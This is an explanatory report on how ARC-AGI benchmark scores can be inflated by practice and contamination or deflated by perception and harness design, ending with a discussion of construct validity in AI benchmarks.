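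Gemini's training data almost certainly included material about ARC. Matching the two digits to ARC's ten colours at random would get both right about once in 90 tries. Gemini wasn't using the common colour code of computer terminals either, in which 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. The public puzzle files contain only digits, so the model must have learned the colour names from something else, such as programs or articles about ARC. The training data probably included the puzzles too, since they have been freely available for years, but the quotation is only indirect evidence of that. A single line also doesn't show how often the model recognises the test.

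It is much less certain whether this recognition raises the score. Recognising ARC can narrow a model's search to patterns involving objects, symmetry and small numbers, and rule out those that would matter in, say, a table of sales figures, but the demonstrations may be enough to do this anyway. GPT-5.2 scored lower with arbitrary symbols in Beger and colleagues' test, which is some evidence that recognition helps. However, besides making ARC harder to recognise, the symbols remove the order of the digits and may be harder for the model to read. A cleaner experiment would train the same model with and without ARC material, but this would be extremely expensive for a leading model.

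The last step in Chollet and colleagues' argument, that familiar material leads to overfitted scores on the private puzzles, depends on how similar the public and private puzzles are. They suggest that the two sets may be too similar but give no measurement of the similarity. In 2019, Chollet listed the lack of any measure of generalisation difficulty as one of ARC's weaknesses.

Whether a developer meant to prepare for the test matters less, because ARC Prize publishes the training puzzles for people to use and an accidental advantage distorts a score as much as a deliberate one. Intent would matter for predicting results on the next version, because a developer who is targeting ARC will start producing similar puzzles as soon as it appears.

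### Comparing public and hidden scores

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes several defences. The organisation forbids companies to retain test data and releases a new version of ARC about once a year. It also tracks the gap between models' scores on the public and semi-private puzzles. Models have probably trained on the public puzzles, which should give them an advantage there, so ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap as a warning sign that the semi-private puzzles may have leaked too.

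ARC Prize accepts a new score from an individual open-source entry only if its public and semi-private results are within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, where the public puzzles are easier, or within 3 points on ARC-AGI-2.

The gap can't detect every kind of practice, however. Suppose a model would score 60% on both sets without any special preparation.

| What happens | Public score | Semi-private score | Gap |
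|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| The model memorises public answers | 75% | 60% | 15 |
| The model memorises answers from both sets | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| The model practises on thousands of similar puzzles | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| The model gets better at reasoning | 75% | 75% | 0 |

Knowledge-dependent overfitting raises both scores together, so it looks the same as better reasoning. A leak of the semi-private set also looks like better reasoning, unless someone has recorded the earlier gap between the scores. Such a leak is especially hard to detect on ARC-AGI-2, where ARC Prize expects almost no gap to begin with. The gap also narrows without a leak as scores approach 100%, because little room is left for a difference.

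Chance can also produce a gap between scores, because each ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set has only 120 puzzles. If the sets were random samples, a system with a true score of 60% on both would get scores that differ by more than the 3-point limit over half the time. Matching the sets for difficulty reduces this variation, but a difference of 4 or 5 points is still poor evidence of cheating.

A new version of the test is a stronger check, at least until developers have had time to practise for it. The ARChitects' system, one of the best entries in the 2024 contest, scored 56% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize found that it scored 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, also fell, from 53% to 3% at medium effort. ARC Prize regards scores below 5% as mostly noise. The drops show that skill on the first version did not carry over to the second, but the new puzzles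 were harder by design, so the scores don't separate the effects of practice from those of difficulty.

Vahdati and colleagues compared seven AI systems on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 and found that every one did worse on the second test, losing between 23% and 77% of its ARC-AGI-1 score. People seem to have had less trouble with the change. Their average scores on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles and on ARC-AGI-2 were 4 points apart, although the two figures come from different studies.

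### Solvers built for ARC

Some developers build systems that solve only grid puzzles. These systems differ greatly in how much training they need.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Andrew Gu, is close to one extreme. It is a neural network with only 76,000 parameters, the numbers set in training (large language models have billions). Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles without any pretraining. It starts from random values on each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, searching for the shortest description from which it can reproduce the puzzle's grids. This search favours rules because a description that captures the rule can be much shorter than one that lists every cell. The network uses the description it finds to fill in the missing grid.

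CompressARC can't have memorised the test or practised on similar puzzles. Its success suggests that about a fifth of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles can be solved with something close to the simplest rule that fits the examples. Such puzzles have little generalisation difficulty in Chollet's sense. But what counts as simple depends on the network's design, which Liao and Gu chose with grid puzzles in mind, so the system has some prior knowledge even though it has almost no experience.

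The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It starts with a draft answer and numerical working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. Chollet and colleagues list TRM among the methods without pretraining, but recursive models of this kind do train on many puzzles and on about 1,000 altered copies of each, so they don't start each puzzle fresh.

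Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a similar result with a small network of the type used in language models. It trained from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card, using the training puzzles and the public evaluation puzzles with their test answers hidden. The rules allow this because any solver may look at a puzzle's demonstrations, but the system can learn from all the test's demonstrations together, while a person works through them one at a time. Vakde adds that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles.

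Other developers supply the knowledge by hand. Case and Danger present AlexNot, a program with no neural network, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. AlexNot searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's grids, guided by hand-written detectors for the core knowledge that ARC assumes. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each.

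NVARC, which won the 2025 contest with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, relied much more on practice. ARC Prize (2025) describes it as combining an improved version of the ARChitects' system with parts based on TRM, and as relying on synthetic data, which here means new puzzles made for training. NVARC also trained further on each test puzzle's demonstrations before answering. Chollet recommended in 2019 that intelligence tests avoid tasks for which developers can generate new data at will. He expected hand-made puzzles to meet this condition, but NVARC's success suggests that they no longer do.

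The company Poetiq added a refinement loop to existing models instead of training a new one. The system runs code for a puzzle, checks the result and fixes any errors, then combines several independent runs, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. With Gemini 3 Pro, the loop raised the ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, while the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. The model's knowledge did not change, so the 23-point gain came from using that knowledge more thoroughly.

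| Solver | Main source of its skill | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Network design, plus the puzzle itself | 20% | 4% |
| TRM | Training on puzzles and altered copies | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's network | Training on public puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | Hand-written detectors and search | – | 13% |
| NVARC | Synthetic puzzles and further training during the test | – | 24% |
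| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | A general model with a refinement loop | – | 54% |

The scores come from different puzzle sets, so small differences mean little. The percentages are also only the skill part of Chollet's formula. CompressARC scores lowest on both versions but has by far the least experience, so it could still rank above some of the others in intelligence.

Refinement loops work well on ARC because a system can test its rule against the demonstrations. But correct-unintended rules, which fit the demonstrations without being the intended rule, also pass this test, and in Beger and colleagues' study they gave the right grid only about half the time. A loop therefore needs another way to choose among the rules that pass. Combining several runs may help if the models tend to agree on the intended rule.

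### The 2026 contest

In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles, compared with NVARC's 24.03% a year earlier. Both Faisal and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) report the result. With 120 puzzles, the margin of error on Chen's score is about 5 points either way, far smaller than the 67-point increase.

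The contest rules make copied answers an unlikely explanation. The systems ran without internet access. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the standings during the contest were based on scores on the semi-private puzzles, while the private set decided the final ranking. Teams can tune their systems to a leaderboard without seeing the puzzles, by submitting many versions and keeping those that score well. Across the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 contests, 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions. Using a separate set for the final ranking prevents most of this tuning.

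It doesn't prevent knowledge-dependent overfitting, because contestants can use openly available models already trained on huge amounts of text. Frieder built an entry on one such model, which has 176 billion parameters and was compressed to fit on the contest's hardware. Several copies of the model independently write and test programs for each puzzle, and a further stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder credits the entry's 87.22% on the public leaderboard to many complementary design and training choices, none decisive on its own. Chollet and colleagues had predicted something like this in January 2026, when they wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to a winning score.

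Methods that don't start from a general language model also improved. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC and reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, and a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69%. Both scores are higher than NVARC's winning score from the year before, though the puzzle set was different. Both are also more than 50 points below Frieder's entry. General pretraining is one plausible reason for the gap with Frieder's entry, but the systems differ in too many ways to be sure.

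### What a narrow system's score shows

In 2025, TRM scored 45% on *ARC-AGI-1* and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 41.8% at medium effort, though the two figures may not come from the same puzzles. The OpenAI model can also write programs, answer questions and translate languages, while TRM can only do the kind of puzzle it trained on. A system can therefore reach this level on ARC with almost no general ability. This doesn't show that o4-mini lacks such ability, but the evidence for it has to come from something other than its ARC score.

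*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces the problem to the form of the puzzles. Each has a single correct answer, and the solver has to find the simplest transformation that fits the demonstrations. The puzzle provides all the information needed, so the solver never has to explore. A system can therefore specialise in such puzzles and still be unable to solve problems where it must gather information itself. The argument was a response to o3's high score on ARC-AGI-1, but it applies equally to Chen's score on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 addresses part of the problem by making solvers explore.

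Chollet hoped in 2019 that a human-level ARC solver would be useful far beyond ARC, because people could teach it a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and said it could prove wrong if ARC turned out to have unintelligent shortcuts. He planned public contests partly to find such shortcuts, which he expected to appear quickly. Entrants in the early contests found none that came close to solving the test, and no entry passed 85% until 2026. Because the winning systems are open source, researchers could now test his hope directly by giving those systems unrelated tasks to learn from demonstrations.

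Defenders of narrow solvers usually reply that solving an unseen puzzle is still generalisation. Each private puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't just look up an answer or apply one fixed procedure. CompressARC is the clearest case, because its only data is the puzzle it is solving. Chollet and colleagues partly agree. They say that AI reasoning systems have shown some fluid intelligence and that the progress is real, although they think the scores are inflated. Chollet's definition also supports the reply, since it measures intelligence relative to a range of tasks, and that range can be narrow.

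The reply is convincing but limited, because generalising to new puzzles of a familiar kind is easier than generalising to a new kind of problem. Chollet distinguishes local generalisation, which handles new cases of a known task, from broad generalisation, which handles situations that are new to the system and that its developer didn't foresee. He meant ARC to test broad generalisation. As developers produce more practice puzzles, the private ones become less novel and the test increasingly measures local generalisation, even if the private puzzles never leak or change.

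A score would be more informative if it came with a description of how the system had practised. ARC Prize plots scores against the cost per puzzle as a measure of efficiency, but that cost covers only the work done during the test. Its testing policy limits running costs to $10,000 and sets no limit on the computing used for pretraining. A system that has practised on a million synthetic puzzles may therefore look more efficient than CompressARC, which spends 20 minutes on each puzzle because it has never practised. The leaderboard's main safeguard against narrow systems is that it generally includes commercial models only from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, on the theory that customers will demand models that are good at more than ARC.

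Chollet's 2019 proposal for testing game-playing systems would measure practice directly. A developer would train a system on one game, and an independent tester would then give it related games that the developer had not seen. For example, a system trained on Dota 2 might have to learn League of Legends. The result would depend on how much play the system needed to reach a set standard in each new game and on how different that game was from the original.

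## Low scores that understate ability

Practice can raise a system's score above what it would manage on unfamiliar problems. A score can also be too low, when a system has the ability a test is supposed to measure but something else about the test keeps it from showing. Someone who takes a matrix test without their glasses may score badly despite reasoning well. For AI systems, the causes usually suspected are poor perception and the harness, the software around a model that sets its tools, memory and input format.

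### Seeing and reasoning

Visual errors lowered the models' image scores on ConceptARC. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in three other sets of picture puzzles. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids and fewer colours. In Bongard-LOGO, one group of drawings shares a property that another group lacks, and the solver decides which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, six pictures show which objects make a board light up, and the solver predicts what new combinations will do.

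The researchers compared two ways of giving a model these puzzles. In the usual method, the model looks at the pictures and gives an answer. In the two-stage method, a model first describes each picture in words without seeing any of the others. A model then uses the descriptions to look for the rule. Since the describing model never sees an input next to its output, it can't work out the rule and pass it on.

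| Puzzles | Model | Score without descriptions | Score with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

On ACRE, the researchers also had GPT-4o, a much stronger model, write the descriptions while LLaVA-1.5 still did the reasoning. The score rose to 82.5%, compared with 93% for GPT-4o alone, so better descriptions closed most of the gap between the two models.

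The researchers also read the models' reasoning on a sample of puzzles, 50 each from Mini-ARC and ACRE and 100 from Bongard-LOGO. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. In each cell below, the first number is for puzzles without descriptions and the second for puzzles with them.

| Earliest error | Mini-ARC | Bongard-LOGO | ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading a demonstration | 38 → 22 | 25 → 10 | 29 → 22 |
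| Inferring the wrong rule | 4 → 9 | 5 → 12 | 6 → 7 |
| Misreading the test picture | 1 → 2 | 7 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Misapplying the rule | 1 → 4 | 1 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| All failures | 44 → 37 | 38 → 27 | 38 → 32 |

Without descriptions, 103 of the 120 failures began with a misread picture. Wang and colleagues conclude that such puzzles test both perception and reasoning, and that the gap between human and machine scores may make machines seem worse at reasoning than they are.

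The counts probably overstate the role of perception, though. When a model misreads a demonstration, its answer doesn't reveal whether it could have found the rule. With descriptions, failures that began with misreading fell by 41 across the three sets, but failures of reasoning rose by 17, so the total fell by only 24. Some of the puzzles the models had misread were evidently too hard for them even with a better description.

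### Whether a description already does some of the reasoning

Wang and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to better perception, because each description covers a single picture. But their instructions told the model to look for things people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. In the bar puzzle, a description might read "a yellow bar four cells tall, a blue bar two cells tall and a red bar one cell tall". This doesn't compare grids, but it gives the heights and leaves out the colour numbers. That partly settles which features matter, so a solver who reads the description is much more likely to think of the tallest-bar rule than the highest-number rule.

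A fair reply to this objection is that objects are part of ARC's core knowledge, so a description that divides a grid into objects only supplies what solvers are expected to know already. That reply doesn't cover a description that picks out height rather than position. The objection also matters less for ACRE, where the solver mainly needs to know which objects are present and whether the board is lit.

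Writing the descriptions also gives the model more text to work with, which may help by itself. As a control, the model could write equally long descriptions that list each picture's contents without grouping them into objects. If those helped just as much, grouping would not be the reason for the improvement.

The study used old models that had no special training for reasoning, and it did not test ARC itself. Many ARC scores also come from puzzles given as text, with no picture to misread. The results are good evidence that poor perception can hide reasoning ability, but not that it explains any particular ARC score.

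*ARC-AGI-3* explains that its games are turn-based because the designers wanted the difficulty to lie in reasoning rather than perception. But *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the test doesn't specify how a model sees a game, so a harness can present the same position as an image, a grid of symbols, a summary of the objects or a list of what has changed.

### Playing without instructions

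An ARC-AGI-3 player can press up to five keys, press an undo button or click on a cell, and has to discover what each action does. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or colour conventions such as green for "go". The designers keep the games' names secret because a name could give away the goal.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, easy enough that random moves sometimes win it, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games.

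Later levels also count for more. In a six-level game, the levels are weighted from 1 to 6, so completing only the first earns at most 1/21 of the score, or about 5%, while the last is worth 29%. A player who beats the human benchmark on a level gets up to 15% extra credit, which can make up for slow play elsewhere but can't raise the total above what the completed levels are worth. Most of the score therefore depends on remembering and combining earlier discoveries, so a harness that makes a model forget them can greatly lower its score.

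### What each harness keeps

A language model carries over nothing from earlier requests except what the harness sends back to it. This matters more in a game than in a single puzzle, because each move is a new request. ARC Prize tests models with two harnesses.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| The model's private reasoning | Discards it after each move | Sends it back with the next request |
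| Old moves and grids, when memory fills up | Drops the oldest | Replaces them with a summary |
| Notes | Invites the model to write notes in its replies | Gives no such invitation |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the adapter uses features that each company built for its own models. Compaction means replacing old material with a summary. The standard harness keeps at most 175,000 characters, enough for about 42 full grids of 4,096 cells at one character per cell.

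Forgetting does the most harm when the model can't look up what it forgot. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tested this with short artificial tasks that required a fact the model had seen much earlier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose the right option every time when it had the whole history. When the harness dropped the oldest turns, the model still succeeded every time if it could look the fact up, but only 7.5% of the time if it couldn't, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. In ARC-AGI-3, the player can always see the current grid but may no longer have access to a rule it worked out 60 moves ago.

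### One model, three scores

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. The standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game afresh at every move. It could see its past moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind them, and eventually it could no longer see the moves either.

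OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, the settings it uses in its own products. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of its earlier length. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company has an interest in the result because it sells the interface it recommends. It also reports only the combined effect of the two settings. But the model was the same in both tests, so the low score understated what Sol could do.

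*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that the same model, Sol, scored much higher in NVIDIA's harness, reaching 85.1% on the public games. The harness lets the model write and run code, gives it a memory, and requires it to predict the result of each batch of moves before playing them. In 22 of the 25 games, the model saved a working program that simulated part of the game.

The 85.1% is harder to interpret as a measure of Sol's own ability. Giving a model its own reasoning back removes an obstacle, whereas making it state and check predictions gives it a method of exploration, and ARC-AGI-3 partly tests whether a player can explore without being told how. Sol still had to make the predictions and write the programs, so both the model and the method deserve some of the credit.

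Lencevicius tried to separate the effects of the individual settings by running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games.

| Harness | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 9.2% |
| Standard, with summaries instead of dropped turns | 63.1% |
| The same, without the invitation to write notes | 36.3% |
| Provider Adapter | 71.8% |

Changing how old turns were handled closed 86% of the gap between the two harnesses, without sending back any private reasoning. The invitation to write notes also seemed to matter. These figures are rough because each is based on one run per game, and two runs of the standard harness on one game scored 58% and 18%. Lencevicius also chose games on which the adapter was already known to help.

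### GPT-6 Astra and the comparison that went wrong

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on the semi-private games with both harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More reasoning effort raised scores a lot with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, where Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to none. One explanation is that the extra effort went into rebuilding what the standard harness had thrown away. Scores so close to 100% also leave little room for improvement. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

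Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, Sol. This was a mistake because Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's from the adapter, so both the model and the harness had changed. The Next Web explains this in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and admits that it made the same mistake. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement.

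The 92-point difference may not split into a fixed 55 points for the new model and 37 for the adapter, because the adapter might have helped Sol by more or less than it helped Astra. In that case, the split would depend on which change was counted first. Finding out would require an adapter score for Sol on the same semi-private games. OpenAI's 38.3% can't be used because it comes from the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder, although Sol did better on them with the standard harness.

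### Should every model get the same harness?

In the scores Faisal reports, the leading models had improved again by December 2026, but the gap between the harnesses remained. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
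| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The case for a common harness is that it holds the software constant. If every company used its own, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better model or better engineers. A company could also tune its harness to the test. The adapter carries reasoning from one request to the next in a form that outsiders can't read, so testers don't know exactly what the model retains. OpenAI acknowledges that a simple harness was meant to make comparisons fairer and weaknesses easier to see.

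The case for a native harness is that it shows what a system can do in normal use. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way, so a test that discards it measures them under a condition most users never encounter. Someone deciding whether to use a model for a long task, or worried about what it might be able to do, would learn more from the adapter score.

The disagreement is about whether testing models with identical software treats them equally. The standard harness lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by about 48. A model that usually has its reasoning kept may lose more points than one that usually writes good notes, so the standard ranking probably reflects note-taking as well as the ability to learn a game. Note-taking is a useful skill, but it is not what most readers think the test measures. The adapter scores, however,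 are too close to 100% to rank the models.

ARC Prize now reports both scores and says that the two harnesses measure different things. That seems right for comparing models with each other. But the adapter is arguably better for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were thinking one move ago. ARC Prize says it aims to test people and machines by the same procedure, and the standard harness takes away this memory, which every human player has.

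A common harness could also summarise old turns instead of dropping them. Lencevicius's results suggest that this would recover much of the loss while treating every company's models alike. Testers could read the summaries, so they would be easier to inspect than private reasoning.

### When the models really did misunderstand

A bad harness doesn't explain every low score. On 1 May 2026, five weeks after the games came out, ARC Prize published its review of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games with the standard harness. The reviewers wrote out a strategy for each public game and compared the models' reasoning with it.

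The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out its purpose. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Opus had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth move and had seen another key apply the paint by its sixth, but it never worked out that it needed to use both to copy the pattern.

Both models also mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong and many other existing games because of some resemblance on the screen. They then wasted moves on actions that would have made sense in those games. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The designers had tried to avoid similarities with existing games, so this was an error in how the model used its knowledge.

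In a third type of failure, which includes the false belief about teleporting, a model won a level without understanding why. ARC Prize also found that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 often came up with the right idea but didn't commit to it. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect and then went back to considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi.

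Forgetting could explain some of this. A model that loses its reasoning after every move may well keep returning to questions it has already answered, and OpenAI later saw much the same behavior in Sol. But forgetting doesn't explain the paint game well. Opus made its two discoveries two moves apart, long before the harness would have dropped anything, and it could still see its earlier moves. Better memory also doesn't correct a false theory, because a model that wrongly thinks it is playing Breakout may simply remember that belief.

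The low scores therefore came partly from a real failure to understand the games. How much is unclear, because the review doesn't count how often each failure occurred or compare the models' play with and without the adapter. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is also less direct, because the model didn't return its reasoning in the normal test. The reviewers instead used separate runs that encouraged it to explain itself.

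Later models have largely overcome these problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, about 146 times GPT-5.5's score, and the harness can't explain the difference because both models used the standard one. ARC Prize observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of them, roughly what the earlier models had failed to do. Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. In the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest, the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

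ARC Prize says that Astra has met the standard set for ARC-AGI-3, but does not call Astra artificial general intelligence, because the test's games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will have tasks that require new ideas.

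## What makes a score a valid measure

How strongly a high score on a test like ARC-AGI-3 indicates intelligence depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its designers say it does. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for qualities, such as personality, that nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height. Reasoning ability is another such quality, so validating a reasoning test requires several kinds of indirect evidence.

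### Four kinds of evidence

One kind concerns the test's content. The items should cover the whole ability and be a fair sample of the tasks that need it. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 don't test exploration, so even a perfect score on them wouldn't show that a system can find things out for itself. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives a less obvious example from the AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger ones.

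For a score to be valid, test-takers also have to reach their answers in the way the test's designers assume. Psychologists call how a person or machine reaches an answer the "response process", and shortcuts are failures of that process. Even if the content of a matrix puzzle test is faultless, a solver can score well by picking the most common size, colour and shape. Nwadike and colleagues describe a question from a test of common sense, in which Sammy wants to go where the people are and the options include a race track, the desert and "populated areas". A solver can get it right just by associating "people" with "populated".

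Practice can change the response process too. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through a fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may complete the next one from habit. The same item can therefore measure reasoning in one system and familiarity in another. A flawed response process can also lower a score, as when a model misreads a picture.

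Scores on other tests provide a third kind of evidence. Scores on two tests of the same ability should largely agree, which is called convergent evidence. For example, people's scores on the HeiQ matrix puzzles closely matched their scores on Raven's Advanced matrices. Scores should agree less with those on tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant evidence. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains why both are necessary. If scores on two mathematics tests agree no better with each other than with scores on a geography quiz, they are no evidence of a separate mathematical ability. The tests may measure only how well a model does in general on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems.

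Finally, a score should predict results outside the test, as HeiQ scores did to some extent for school grades. For AI systems, people usually care about performance at real work.

### From a score to an ability

The inference from "system S scores high on test T" to "S has ability A" needs four premises:

1. S would get a similar score if someone tested it again in the same way.
2. The items in T are a fair sample of the tasks that require A.
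3. S solved most of the items by using A.
4. S can also use A on tasks outside T.
5. Therefore, S has ability A.

| Premise | Evidence it needs | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeated runs, a margin of error, a checked answer key | One lucky run |
| 2 | A definition of A and a sound method of choosing items | Every puzzle turns out to involve symmetry |
| 3 | Puzzle-withheld controls, perturbation tests, stated rules, knowledge of the training data | The solver counts features of the answer options |
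| 4 | Scores on related and unrelated tests, results in real use | The system can solve only puzzles in the test's own format |

If the third premise is true, S used A, so it must have A to some degree. The second and fourth premises extend the conclusion from the items S solved to everything else the ability's name covers. They are easier to defend when the name is narrower. For example, the Tiny Recursive Model's score on ARC-AGI-1 is good evidence that it can solve many small grid puzzles, but very weak evidence that it has fluid intelligence.

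The premises can also be partly true. In Beger and colleagues' study, o3 solved 75.6% of the ConceptARC puzzles when given them as text with access to Python, and it stated the intended rule for 72.7% of those it solved. It therefore gave both a correct grid and the intended rule on 55% of the puzzles. If o3 used the rules it stated, 55% is a better estimate than the raw score of how often it recognised and applied the designers' concept.

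The argument from a low score needs a different third premise, that S failed because it lacked A. A harness that discards a model's reasoning makes this premise doubtful but doesn't affect the argument from a high score. A test can therefore be misleading when systems fail it even if it is trustworthy when they pass.

### What benchmark designers report

Bean and colleagues investigated how often the designers of language model benchmarks provide such evidence. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini then removed papers that were clearly off topic, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Tests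 of reasoning made up 18.5% of them.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives a definition that is widely agreed | about 41% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Chooses at least some items because they were readily available | 39.3% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
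| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |

According to the published figures, 78.2% of the benchmarks define what they measure, and 52.2% of those definitions are widely agreed. The other 47.8% of the definitions are contested, as a definition of "harmlessness" would be. About 41% of the benchmarks therefore have a widely agreed definition of what they measure.

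The percentages describe what designers wrote, and a test can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. The reviewers' judgements also varied. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that organisations publish themselves, as ARC Prize does. These limitations don't easily account for the rarity of statistical tests, which take little effort to run and are easy for a reviewer to spot.

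Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define what they want to measure, keep other demands (such as a strict output format) from affecting the score, choose items that represent the full range of tasks, and discuss the weaknesses of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse the models' errors, and explain why the benchmark measures what they say it does.

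Bean and colleagues illustrate this advice with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Its designers say it tests informal reasoning, but a solver also has to read well and do arithmetic. The designers gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would instead let every model answer with an expression such as 12 × 7 + 5 and have the scoring software calculate the result. They would also hold some problems back, because models did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of school mathematics, but that its connection to logical reasoning is less clear.

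The recommendations cover response process less thoroughly. Error analysis examines wrong answers, so it can miss a shortcut that produces right ones. Bean and colleagues suggest adding reworded and rearranged versions of items, which would expose some shortcuts. But a designer could follow most of their list without examining how a system reached its right answers.

More recent evidence suggests that such problems are still common. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) cites audits of tests for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. The audits often found faulty answer checking, harnesses that a system could exploit, contamination and missing statistical tests. The paper recommends that benchmarks diagnose failures as well as report an average score.

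### Separating ability from size and error

Comparing a benchmark with similar ones provides some initial convergent evidence. Kearns, who worked on the review, went further in a master's thesis by estimating the abilities behind the scores of thousands of models.

Psychologists use factor analysis for this purpose. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few underlying abilities, or factors, plus an error specific to that test, such as the effect of a confusing instruction. Tests of the same ability should all give it a large weight, and other tests should give it a small one. Language models add a complication because they differ enormously in size, and larger ones tend to do better at almost everything. Two tests might agree only because large models do well on both. Kearns therefore included size:

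ability = effect of size × log(number of parameters) + a part that size does not explain

adjusted score = weight × ability + error

When there are several abilities, the second line has one term for each. The adjustment allows for guessing and keeps predicted scores from going above 100%. For example, if each question has two options, a model whose ability matches the test's difficulty should score 75%, halfway between the 50% expected from guessing and a perfect score.

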